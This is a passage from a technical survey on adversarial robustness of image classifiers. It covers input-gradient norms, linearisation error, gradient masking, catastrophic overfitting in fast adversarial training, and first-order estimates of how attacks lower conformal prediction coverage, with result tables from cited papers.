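In their experiments on enlarged images, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also compared the linear estimate of the rise in loss with the average rise measured under PGD. Dividing the measured rise by ε gives the average slope between the clean and the attacked image. This slope was about twice the gradient norm at the clean image, so the linear estimate was only about half the measured rise. The attack budget ε was 0.08% of the pixel range, about a fortieth of 8/255. But the relation between the slope and the gradient norm was stable throughout training, so the gradient norm was still useful for ranking networks.

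The comparison also depends on which images are used. After about 50 passes through the data, gradient norms kept falling on the training images but rose on the test images. Measuring the norm only on training images would therefore have made the network look increasingly robust while it was becoming more fragile.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) compared public ImageNet models on 10,000 images. Swin is a family of vision transformers, and Swin-L is larger than Swin-B. The attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The last three columns give the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient at clean images.

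| Network and training | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Norm, all images | Norm where PGD failed | Norm where PGD succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 0.0% | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 35.0% | 57 | 12 | 87 |
| Swin-B, standard | 0.0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 56.2% | 37 | 11 | 76 |
| Swin-L, standard | 0.0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 59.6% | 34 | 7 | 76 |

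The adversarially trained networks have gradient norms 50 to 100 times smaller than those of the standard networks, and among the adversarially trained networks, a smaller norm goes with higher accuracy under attack. The three standard networks also differ considerably in gradient norm, but all have zero accuracy under attack. The correlation across networks is therefore strong, but adversarial training changes much else besides the gradient norm.

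More robust networks can also have larger gradients. *The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025) reports that adversarial training raised the average input gradient norm, leaving fewer images with low norms. Saturation may be the reason. The loss gradient contains the factor 1 − p_y, so a standard network that is almost certain of the right label has a gradient near zero, while an adversarially trained network is usually less certain.

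### Comparing inputs to one network

The last two columns of the table compare images within each network. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the average norm was about seven times as large where PGD succeeded as where it failed. However, the network misclassified 23% of the images before the attack, and these make up more than half of the 41% counted as successes. A misclassified image usually has a large loss gradient because the factor 1 − p_y is close to one. Part of the sevenfold difference therefore comes from images that were misclassified before the attack, and is little evidence of how hard the correct predictions are to overturn.

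On the standard ResNet-50, PGD failed on only 25 of the 10,000 images (0.25%), and their average gradient norm was 0.03. AutoAttack succeeded on all 25. A ranking by gradient norm would have put these images among the safest, but PGD probably failed on them only because their gradients were too small for it to use.

### Training with a gradient penalty

Adding a gradient penalty to the training loss is a more direct test of whether small gradients cause robustness. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, minimise the average over the training images of

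L(x) + (λ/2) ‖∇ₓL(x)‖\*²,

where L is the loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training on one-step attacks has a similar effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that averaging the losses on a clean image and its one-step attacked version gives, to first order, L + (ε/2)‖∇ₓL‖\*.

The penalty makes training more expensive. To update the weights, the optimiser needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, but the penalty already contains a derivative with respect to the input. The standard solution, double backpropagation, first computes the input gradient and then differentiates its norm through all the steps of that computation. Finlay and Oberman avoid this with a finite difference. If u is the unit vector along the input gradient and h is a small step, then

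‖∇ₓL(x)‖₂ ≈ (L(x + hu) − L(x))/h.

They compute u once and treat it as a constant, so ordinary backpropagation can differentiate the right-hand side. On CIFAR-10 this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation. The approximation also includes some of the loss's curvature between x and x + hu, so the penalty discourages linearisation error as well as large gradients.

Their CIFAR-10 results, with the best of several attacks on each of 1,000 images, were as follows:

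| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.4% | 70.8% | 98.9% | 2.1 |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 9.0% | 18.5% | 58.7% | 5.2 |
| Adversarial, budget 2/255 | 6.2% | 16.8% | 53.9% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, budget 8/255 | 16.3% | 22.9% | 46.0% | 12.1 |

The penalty took half the time of the best adversarial training and nearly matched it at 2/255, but was almost 13 percentage points behind at 8/255. On ImageNet, the strongest penalty cut the top-5 error (the share of images whose true label is not among the five most likely) from 90% to 53% at 2/255, but the error was still 96% at 8/255.

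Finlay and Oberman point out that a small gradient does not guarantee robustness by itself. Their guarantee, like the one for the membership test, also requires a large enough gap between the loss and the level at which errors begin, and a small linearisation error.

### A penalty on natural images only

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied a gradient penalty to a Swin-B network on ImageNet, starting from a standard pretrained model. They trained for 100 passes through the data without attacking any images. Their loss is

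0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL‖₁, with ε = 4/255,

where σ = 0.225 accounts for the rescaling of the pixel values. With both weights equal to 1, this would be the linear estimate of the loss after an ℓ∞ attack. A training step took 63% as long as a step of adversarial training with three-step PGD. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
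|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalised network is almost as robust as the adversarially trained one at small budgets and 4.5 percentage points behind at 4/255. With 100-step PGD at budgets up to 32/255, the difference stayed below 10 points, and both accuracies eventually fell towards zero. These results are unlikely to be due to gradients that are merely unhelpful for finding attacks, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients. The penalised network also kept 63.6% accuracy against attacks computed on the adversarially trained network, compared with 54% against attacks computed directly on the penalised network.

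This is the best evidence that penalising the gradient norm makes a network more robust, but the benefit depends on the activation function. In a ResNet-50 with ReLU, the penalty reduced clean accuracy to 16.9%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was only 6.8%. Replacing ReLU with GeLU, a smooth function of similar shape, raised these figures to 60.3% and 30.0%. With adversarial training, the same change raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 31.6% to 32.6%.

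Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to the jumps in ReLU's slope. The penalty depends on slopes, so it can jump when a small change in the weights switches a neuron on or off, and the derivative that gradient descent uses doesn't reflect that jump. But Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks also used ReLU and became more robust. Their finite difference compares the loss at two points, which may smooth over some of the jumps, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains their different results.

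A small gradient at the clean image doesn't explain robustness at 4/255 by itself. The penalty reduced the average ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient from 28.7 to 0.31, but it also reduced the average curvature, the fastest rate at which the gradient changes at the clean image, from about a million to 0.79, even though the loss contained no explicit curvature term. Even this low curvature is too high for a guarantee at 4/255. The ratio of curvature to gradient norm averaged 2.15, and at that ratio the margin of error equals the linear estimate at an ℓ2 budget of 2/2.15 = 0.93. An ℓ∞ change of 4/255 to a 224 × 224 colour image can have an ℓ2 length of 6.1. The network must therefore behave well over a much larger region than the gradient and curvature at the clean image can guarantee. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the robustness partly to the smoothness of modern architectures.

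The adversarially trained network was more robust than the penalised one, though its averages at clean images were nearly the same, with a gradient norm of 0.31 and a curvature of 0.75. Along the attack path away from the clean image, the gradient norm rises in both networks, but faster in the penalised one.

Networks can also gain robustness from training that doesn't control the size of the gradient. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained the logit gradients to line up with the edges in the image, with no penalty on their norm. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

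More recent attempts to limit a network's sensitivity have had mixed results. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises sensitivity along a few directions, recomputed at each training step. For inputs with 784 dimensions, seven directions accounted for about two thirds of the effect of attacks. The training took about as much computation as 2.8 steps of PGD, but the network was substantially less robust at large perturbation budgets than networks trained with multi-step adversarial training. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) encourages smooth gradients during training and reports a gain of only 1.04 percentage points under ten-step PGD at 8/255.

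### Small gradients with unstable directions

A multi-step attack needs gradients that keep pointing in a useful direction, and their norm doesn't measure this. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picks a label at random according to its probabilities, or half the time uniformly at random, and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right. For a six-layer network on CIFAR-10, accuracy was as follows:

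| Attack | Standard training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| ℓ2 PGD, budget 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| ℓ∞ PGD, budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| Adaptive PGD, from AutoAttack | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| ℓ2 PGD computed on the standard network | 5.8% | 8.3% |

The last attack rules out the large gain in robustness that the first attack suggested. Its perturbations, within the same budget of 7, reduce the second network's accuracy to 8.3%, so the network's accuracy under the best possible attack can't be higher than that. PGD failed to find these perturbations when it used the network's own gradients.

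The average gradient norm was 1.95 with reinforcement learning, only 10% lower than the 2.16 with standard training. But the gradient's direction was much less stable. The cosine similarity between gradients at successive PGD steps (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they are opposite) was about −0.2 with reinforcement learning and about 0.8 with standard training. This instability is the more likely cause of PGD's failure, though Zou and colleagues also blame the smaller gradients. Their ℓ2 attack rescales every gradient to the same length before taking a step, so a smaller norm doesn't shorten the steps.

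The attack may also have been weak in general. An ℓ2 budget of 7 is 14 times the conventional 0.5, yet a ResNet-18 with standard training still had 46% accuracy at that budget. Zou and colleagues suggest that such networks learn smoother representations, but they did not report results for the other attacks on this network in the same comparison.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training did help against stronger attacks. Compared with adversarial training alone, the combination raised accuracy from 24.9% to 36.3% under adaptive PGD and from 19.6% to 32.4% under Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so unstable gradients alone can't explain this gain.

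Networks with ordinary adversarial training tend to have stable gradients. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, computed attacks on one ImageNet network and tested them on others, with and without randomly resizing the image before each gradient step. Resizing raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% for attacks computed on a standard ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% for attacks computed on an adversarially trained one. Their measurements suggest, but don't establish, that random resizing helps by averaging out noise in the gradient, and that the adversarially trained network had little noise to remove. They also used the consistency of gradients around clean images to predict whether resizing would help, but this worked no better than knowing how the network had been trained.

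## Why the linear estimate fails for larger attacks

The linear estimate uses the gradient at the clean input for the attacker's whole path. If the gradient were the same everywhere in the ball, a single FGSM step would be the best possible attack, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. In real networks the gradient changes along the path, which can happen gradually because the score is curved, or abruptly because neurons switch on and off. Some training methods produce networks whose gradient at the clean input is a poor guide to how the score changes nearby.

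### Gradients that grow or turn

After a small step δ, the gradient is roughly g + Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the score's second derivatives. The part of Hδ along g changes the gradient's length, and the part at right angles to g changes its direction.

The earlier example s(x) = x² showed how a growing gradient makes the linear estimate too low. A turning gradient can do the same.

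Take the score s(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10x₁x₂ and an ℓ2 budget of 0.1. At the origin the gradient is (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 along it raises the score by exactly 0.1, which matches the linear estimate. But at the end of the step the gradient is (1, 1), so it has turned by 45 degrees. The best attack within the budget is a step of 0.1 at 30 degrees to the original gradient, which raises the score by 0.13. So a one-step gradient attack can match the linear estimate exactly even though the estimate is too low for the best attack within the same budget.

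Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, derive how fast the gradient turns. For a short step of size α in direction v, the cosine between the gradients at its two ends is approximately

1 − (α²/2) ‖h⊥‖², with h = Hv/‖g‖₂,

where h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. The curvature is divided by the gradient norm, so a small gradient turns more easily than a large one under the same curvature.

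### Neurons that switch

The function s(x) = x + 20 · max(0, x − 0.01) behaves like a network with one ReLU neuron. At x = 0 its slope is 1 and its second derivative is zero. For a budget of 8/255, the linear estimate of the increase in s is 0.031. But the neuron switches on at x = 0.01 and the slope jumps to 21, so s rises by 0.46.

The logits of a ReLU network consist of many such linear pieces. Within a piece, their second derivatives are zero, so the score's only curvature comes from the softmax. Derivatives of any order at the clean input do not show where the next piece begins or how steep it is. The earlier curvature bound, βε²/2, therefore does not help if β comes from second derivatives at the clean input.

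In a CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, Lee and Chandrakasan found that an FGSM attack at 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU neurons on or off. It also changed which input was largest in 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which pass on only the largest value in a small group. They then computed the gradient as if each ReLU were a smooth function, so that neurons close to switching on also contributed. For a wide residual network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, this lowered accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 from 49.74% to 39.69%. Accuracy under PGD fell only from 4.06% to 3.79%. PGD depends less on the linear regions around the clean image because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

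### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are small or misleading at an input even though a small change to that input can change the output a lot. The saturated softmax is the simplest case, since it makes the gradient almost zero. Masking can also occur when the gradient is large. The earlier function x − 10x² rises from 0 at x = 0 to a peak at x = 0.05, then falls back to 0 at x = 0.1. With a budget of 0.1, a full FGSM step therefore leaves the function's value unchanged, while half a step might push the label out of the prediction set.

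Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the training loss along the gradient and found that, in networks with masked gradients, it rises sharply close to the image and then falls rapidly. One masked network had an average gradient norm 17 times that of a network trained by the same method without masking. The masked network looked robust under FGSM, but its gradient norm correctly suggested that it was fragile.

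### Measuring the linearisation error

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the largest gap between the training loss and its tangent anywhere in the ball. Written for a score, it is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |s(x+δ, y) − s(x,y) − ⟨g, δ⟩|.

Let γ be the largest error of the linear estimate over all attacks within the budget, which is the error r from the membership test. No attack within the budget can move the score by more than ε‖g‖\* + γ. This bound also holds for ReLU networks, because it doesn't require a limit on how fast the gradient changes. But γ is hard to compute. Qin and colleagues searched for the maximum with 50 gradient steps, which can miss it, so their measured value may be too low to give a guarantee.

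For wide residual networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, the linear estimate's error γ at 8/255 was around 10 after training with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 after training with four or more. Because the loss is −log p_y, an error of 0.1 means that the true label's probability is off by a factor of 1.1, and an error of 10 means a factor of 22,000. Under the strongest attack, the networks trained with one or two steps had an accuracy of 0%. Accuracy was 45.9% with four steps and only 46.1% with sixteen.

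Gomes uses a relative error instead. If l is the logit of the predicted label and l̂ its linear estimate, the error at a perturbed image x′ is

|l̂(x′) − l(x′)| / |l(x′)|.

The table shows the average for several CIFAR-10 networks of that period and their accuracies at 8/255. The last column is the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations.

| Training | FGSM accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Error at 8/255 | Error at 16/255 | Cosine at 8/255 |
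|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ResNet-18) | 43.0% | 0.0% | 3.85 | 30.2 | 0.06 |
| PGD at 8/255 | 35.0% | 27.5% | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 39.0% | 33.0% | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 64.0% | 57.0% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Feature scattering | 71.5% | 39.0% | 2.01 | 8.01 | 0.48 |
| FGSM at 8/255, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 3.37 | 148.5 | 0.07 |

The attack size at which the linear estimate fails therefore depends on the network. At 8/255, the estimate misses the standard network's logit by almost four times the logit's own value. For the network trained with adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the images, the error is 9% at 8/255 and 24% at twice that budget.

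The relative error is a flawed measure because a logit near zero can make it very large, which may explain the 148.5. Adding a constant to every logit also changes the relative error but not the probabilities. For prediction sets, γ computed on the score itself is better because it can be compared directly with a label's slack.

### How one-step training collapses

Training on PGD attacks is slow because every step requires several extra passes through the network. Training on FGSM attacks is much faster and works at first. Then, often within a single pass through the training data (an epoch), accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while accuracy under FGSM rises sharply. This is called catastrophic overfitting, and here the network has overfitted to one kind of attack, not to the training images. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it happened around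 epoch 23. Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, restarted a similar run just before its collapse and measured it batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch:

1. Up to batch 140, the network resists PGD. Along the FGSM direction, long steps do more harm than short ones, as they should.
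2. From batch 140 to 392, accuracy under PGD falls to zero, and the distance that DeepFool needs to cross the decision boundary shrinks. FGSM steps of every length become less effective.
3. From batch 392 to 784, the gradient norm rises quickly and a new decision boundary forms near the attacked images. Short steps are now more harmful than long ones.

After the collapse, the most harmful FGSM step was about 20% of the full length, or 1.6/255. The gradient norm rose steeply only after the classifier had lost its robustness, so in this run it would have been a poor early warning.

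Teymourian and colleagues found a similar pattern in another collapsed network. Its accuracy dropped sharply for FGSM steps of 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. Steps in the opposite direction were harmless at 2/255 but harmful at 6/255. A prediction set from such a network could lose its true label at a quarter of the budget and regain it at the full step.

This can happen when the loss rises and then falls again along the attack step. One-step training penalises the loss only at the end of the full step, so it can reduce that loss either by making the network flatter, as intended, or by producing this rise and fall. In the second case, the training attack no longer does any harm, and the network is in effect training on clean images.

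Once the network has collapsed, the training loss does not correct it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights that was still robust. Along the straight line between the two, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by about three quarters. Accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% over the 100 batches in which most of the collapse took place.

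### What sets off the collapse

Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute the failure to the length of the perturbation, since longer steps have a larger linearisation error. A common fix is to take the FGSM step from a random point in the ball. In their experiments, this raised the largest budget that avoided collapse from 6/255 to 9/255. They argue that this works because it shortens the typical perturbation from 8/255 to about 7/255 per colour value. Shortening the ordinary FGSM step to 7/255 gave almost the same accuracy under PGD (45.35%) as the random start (45.60%).

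Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, however. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli kept the random start but stopped clipping the result back into the budget. This made the perturbations longer than plain FGSM steps, by roughly 15% if the random part is unrelated to the gradient's signs. Yet the largest safe budget rose from 8/255 to 11/255.

How the attack chooses its direction also matters. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network on ten-step PGD attacks but moved every colour value to its limit, as FGSM does. It reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for FGSM training. Both the modified PGD training and FGSM training used images at the corners of the cube, so the difference between them came from the search for a good corner. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*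 (2026) likewise attributes the failure to the limited directions of one-step attacks, and compares it to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that controls a network's output.

Some training images are also more likely than others to cause collapse. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average gradient norm during a run that did not collapse. They then provoked a collapse by training a new network with a longer step, 14/255. The loss became distorted first around the 10% of images with the largest norms, peaking in the middle of the budget. They also trained separate networks on only large-norm or only small-norm images, for the same number of iterations. None collapsed with a step of 10/255, but as the step grew, the networks trained on large-norm images collapsed first.

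This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the choice of images changed the outcome. But images with a large gradient norm also tend to be harder for the network to classify. Pan found that images lost their robustness earliest when their true label had the smallest lead in logits. The experiments don't separate the effect of the gradient from that of difficulty.

To prevent collapse, Huang and colleagues give each image a smaller step when its recent gradient norm is larger. In one test, the network didn't collapse even though the average step was 10.8/255, longer than the usual 8/255.

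### Training for local linearity

Several methods try to keep the linear estimate accurate during training. GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, penalises

1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x+η)),

where L is the training loss and η is a random point in the ball. This keeps the gradient's direction stable but places no limit on its length.

Qin and colleagues find the perturbation δ where the tangent fits the loss worst, then penalise both the error there, γ, and the size of the linear term, |⟨g, δ⟩|. Their method needs a smooth loss, so they replace ReLU with a smooth function. On ImageNet, a ResNet-152 trained this way with two-step searches for δ kept 47.0% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255, compared with 39.7% after adversarial training with 30 steps. Training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, both models' accuracy was close to 6%.

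They also show that penalising γ alone can limit the slope. The loss −log p_y is a convex function of the logits, so it normally curves when the logits move. A loss that is nearly straight around a confidently classified image must therefore be nearly flat. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with two-step searches to minimise only γ and the clean loss kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training.

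In *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, Li and Yu (2022) apply a similar penalty with a one-step attack. They found that the linearisation error jumped when FGSM training collapsed and stayed negligible in multi-step training.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, work with the logits instead of the input. If the attack changes the logits from z to z′, then

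L(z′) ≤ L(z) + ⟨∇L(z), z′ − z⟩ + ¼‖z′ − z‖₂².

Training on the right-hand side of the inequality penalises errors on clean images, logit changes that raise the loss, and large logit changes in any direction. The inequality holds only for the attacked image used in training, so a weak attack still leaves the rest of the ball unchecked.

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under identical conditions. The table shows some of its results, along with those of Pan's later method in the same setting.

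| Method | What it adds to one-step training | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Nothing | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 |
| GradAlign | Stable gradient direction | 48.0% ± 0.6 | 94 |
| ELLE | Small deviation from linearity | 32.5% ± 25.3 | 49 |
| Pan | Similar logits before and after the attack, and weight resets | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 63 |
| PGD with averaged weights | (multi-step training) | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 |

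FGSM scores above zero because the benchmark keeps the best version of each network from the whole run. ELLE's scores vary about as much as they would if one of three runs had collapsed. A linearity penalty therefore doesn't reliably prevent collapse. GradAlign was stable here, but it takes almost three times as long as plain FGSM.

Pan's method tracks accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images and resets the weights to their running average when accuracy falls more than eight points below its best value. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of the four runs with resets did, though Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset works only if the averaged weights are still robust, so it fails with plain FGSM training, where the average drifts too.

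Teymourian and colleagues use second-order information to choose the length of the attack. Let ρ be the slope in the direction of the step at its end, divided by the slope at its start. If a trial step of length α₀ reduces the slope to a fraction ρ of its initial value, and the slope keeps falling at the same rate, it reaches zero at

α\* = α₀/(1 − ρ).

A quadratic loss peaks at this step size. If ρ is 1 or more, the loss has no peak ahead and SORA uses its maximum step. SORA estimates ρ from gradients that training already computes, and draws the change to each colour value at random between 0 and α\*. It aims the attack at the loss's peak, which the old method would have stepped past, and doesn't force the loss to be linear.

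On CIFAR-10, SORA's adaptive step was nearly always at its maximum, which suggests the loss stayed close to linear. On PathMNIST, a set of pathology images, the step changed throughout training at the same budget of 8/255. SORA reached 35.5% accuracy under AutoAttack there, while FGSM and two other fast methods stayed below 2%. Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%.

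### Checking the estimate on a given network

The check that takes the least computation is to compute the label's score at several step lengths along the attack direction, say every tenth of the budget. If the linear estimate is good, the scores plotted against step length lie close to a straight line. If the score peaks before the full step, a test using only the full step would understate how far the attack can move it. A prediction set requires this check in the direction that raises the score for labels inside the set and in the direction that lowers it for labels outside.

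Comparing one-step with multi-step attacks tests the direction of input changes as well as their length. Before the collapse in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. In Gomes's table, accuracy under AutoAttack is 7.5 points lower than under FGSM for the network trained with PGD at 8/255, and 73 points lower for the collapsed network.

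The multi-step attack has to be strong enough, though. Pan's collapsed network appeared to have 86% accuracy under a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255. Lee and Chandrakasan give a less extreme case, a network trained with excessive weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Its accuracy was 7.11% against five PGD steps but less than 0.1% against 100. A network without the penalty had 0.12% accuracy against five steps. Starting the five-step attack in a direction of high curvature lowered the 7.11% to 4.82% with the same total number of backpropagation passes. Including an attack that uses no gradients also helps, because if it does better than PGD, the gradients are probably masked.

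The gradients at the two ends of the path give a third check, at the cost of one more backpropagation pass. For a quadratic score, the change over the full step is

ε‖g‖\* (1 + ρ)/2.

A ρ of 1 means the linear estimate holds along the path, a ρ of 3 means the score rises twice as far as predicted, and a ρ of −1 means it returns to where it started. The cosine between the two gradients should also be computed. In the earlier example x₁ + 10x₁x₂, ρ is exactly 1, but the cosine is 0.71 and a better attack exists in another direction. During FGSM training, Teymourian and colleagues saw this cosine begin to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

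Neither number rules out a bump between the two ends, because ReLU neurons can switch on and off again along the way. A low cosine doesn't prove masking either, because the standard ResNet-18 in Gomes's table has a cosine between attacks of only 0.06, about the same as the collapsed network. Gomes warns that typical values differ between architectures and recommends comparing a network with a known robust one of the same architecture.

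## How an attack lowers coverage to first order

The gradient norm at an input estimates whether an attacker can push the true label out of the prediction set, and combining these estimates over all inputs predicts how far coverage falls. If the threshold q comes from clean data, coverage under attack is F_adv(q), the share of true-label scores that are at or below q after the attack. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* shows that this is lower than clean coverage if the attack shifts the whole distribution of true-label scores upwards. It gives no formula for the size of the drop, but a simple one exists for small attacks.

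### Only inputs near the threshold matter

Let S be the true-label score of a random clean input and G the gradient norm of that score. In the linear model, the best attack raises the score to S + εG, so the attacker removes the true label when

q − εG < S ≤ q.

For inputs with gradient norm g, this is a strip of width εg just below the threshold. Let p(s,g) be the joint density of scores and gradient norms. If ε is small, the density hardly changes across the strip, and the share of inputs that lose their true label is

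∫ εg · p(q,g) dg = ε h c,

where h is the density of true-label scores at q, and c is the mean gradient norm among inputs whose true-label score equals q. Coverage under attack is therefore

P(Y ∈ C(X′)) ≈ 1 − α − ε h c.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 test images have true-label scores spread evenly over the last 0.1 below the threshold. The density h is then (100/1,000)/0.1 = 1. Half of these images have a gradient norm of 0.5 and half have 1.5, so c = 1. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise the scores in the first half by 0.016 and those in the second half by 0.047. This removes the true label from the prediction sets of about 8 images in the first half and 24 in the second. Coverage falls by 3.1 percentage points, which matches the formula.

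The gradient norms of the other 900 images don't affect this result, as long as none is large enough to move a score across a gap of more than 0.1. The average gradient norm over a test set can therefore be a poor guide to the loss of coverage. A network could have large gradients on images with very low true-label scores and lose almost no coverage under a small attack.

The same argument works for any small change to the inputs if we replace G with the rate at which the change raises the score. For random noise that is equally likely to point in any direction, this rate averages zero among the inputs at the threshold. About as many true labels enter the set as leave it, so coverage doesn't change to first order.

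Applying a strictly increasing function φ to the score does not change the formula's result either. It divides the density of the scores at the threshold by φ′(q) and multiplies the gradient norm there by φ′(q), so the product hc stays the same. For example, the scores 1 − p_y and −log p_y have very different gradient norms when the true label has a low probability, but the formula gives the same loss of coverage for both.

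A defender can estimate h and c from held-out examples with scores close to q. If h is 1, about 200 of 10,000 examples fall in a window of width 0.02 around q. The defender needs to run backpropagation only on these 200, and the sampling error in h is about 7%.

### How small the attack has to be

The formula assumes that the density of scores is constant over the range the attack covers. But with a 90% coverage target, the threshold usually lies in the upper tail of the true-label scores, where the density increases toward lower scores. As the attack grows, each additional unit of budget therefore removes more labels.

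In a simple case, the score is linear in the input, with the same gradient norm everywhere, and the true-label scores follow a normal distribution. The attack then raises every true-label score by the same amount, which shifts the whole distribution upwards.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Exact coverage | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.1 | 88.1% | 88.2% |
| 0.5 | 78.3% | 81.2% |
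| 1 | 61.1% | 72.5% |
| 2 | 23.6% | 54.9% |

In this example, the linear estimate is exact for each input, so all of the error comes from the changing density. With a real network, linearising each score adds further error.

A few inputs with very large gradients can cause the opposite error. Suppose that h is 1 and that, at every score, 99% of inputs have a gradient norm of 0.5 and 1% have a norm of 200. The mean is about 2.5, so the formula predicts a loss of 7.8 points at a budget of 8/255. But only 1% of inputs have large gradients, so they can't lower coverage by more than one point. The others lower it by about 1.6 points, so the total loss is at most 2.6 points.

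Computing the gradient norm for every held-out example avoids both errors. The linear model's coverage is then the share of examples whose true label is in the set and at an estimated distance of at least ε from the threshold. This count reflects the actual density and the spread of the gradient norms. The product hc is the density of these estimated distances at zero, so the formula describes only the start of the coverage curve that the count traces. Neither method corrects the linearisation error.

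### Calibrating on attacked examples

A defender can compensate for the loss by attacking the calibration examples too, with a budget ε_cal. If q stayed the same, this attack would push a share ε_cal·h·c of the true-label scores above the threshold. Raising q by a small amount Δ brings back a share hΔ, so the new threshold is

q′ ≈ q + ε_cal·c.

Qian and Xing prove this as a lemma, but they state it for the true label's probability, which an attack lowers, rather than for the score. Their proof requires a positive density at the threshold and a conditional mean gradient norm that is continuous there. Their lemma is a special case of a result in operations research by Hong (2009), who showed that the sensitivity of a quantile to a parameter can be written as a conditional expectation.

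If the attacker then uses a budget ε_test on the test input, the two effects partly cancel:

P(Y ∈ C(X′)) ≈ 1 − α − (ε_test − ε_cal) h c.

In the example with h = c = 1, calibrating at 8/255 raises the threshold by 0.031. The formula then predicts coverage of 91.6% for a test attack of 4/255, 90% for 8/255 and 88.4% for 12/255.

When ε_test = ε_cal, the result doesn't depend on the linear model, because applying the same attack to the calibration and test examples restores exchangeability at any budget. This holds even if the attack is weak or the network has masked gradients. But the guarantee covers only that attack, so a stronger attack with the same budget can still lower coverage.

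To protect against several known attacks, a defender can run all of them on each calibration example and keep the highest true-label score. These maximum scores are exchangeable with the corresponding maximum for the test input, so coverage stays at or above the target whichever attack on the list the attacker chooses. Carlevaro, Oneto and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient and Robust Conformal Prediction under a Realistic Threat Model*, also restore coverage against newly discovered attacks by incorporating them. Neither approach guarantees coverage against an attack the defender doesn't know about.

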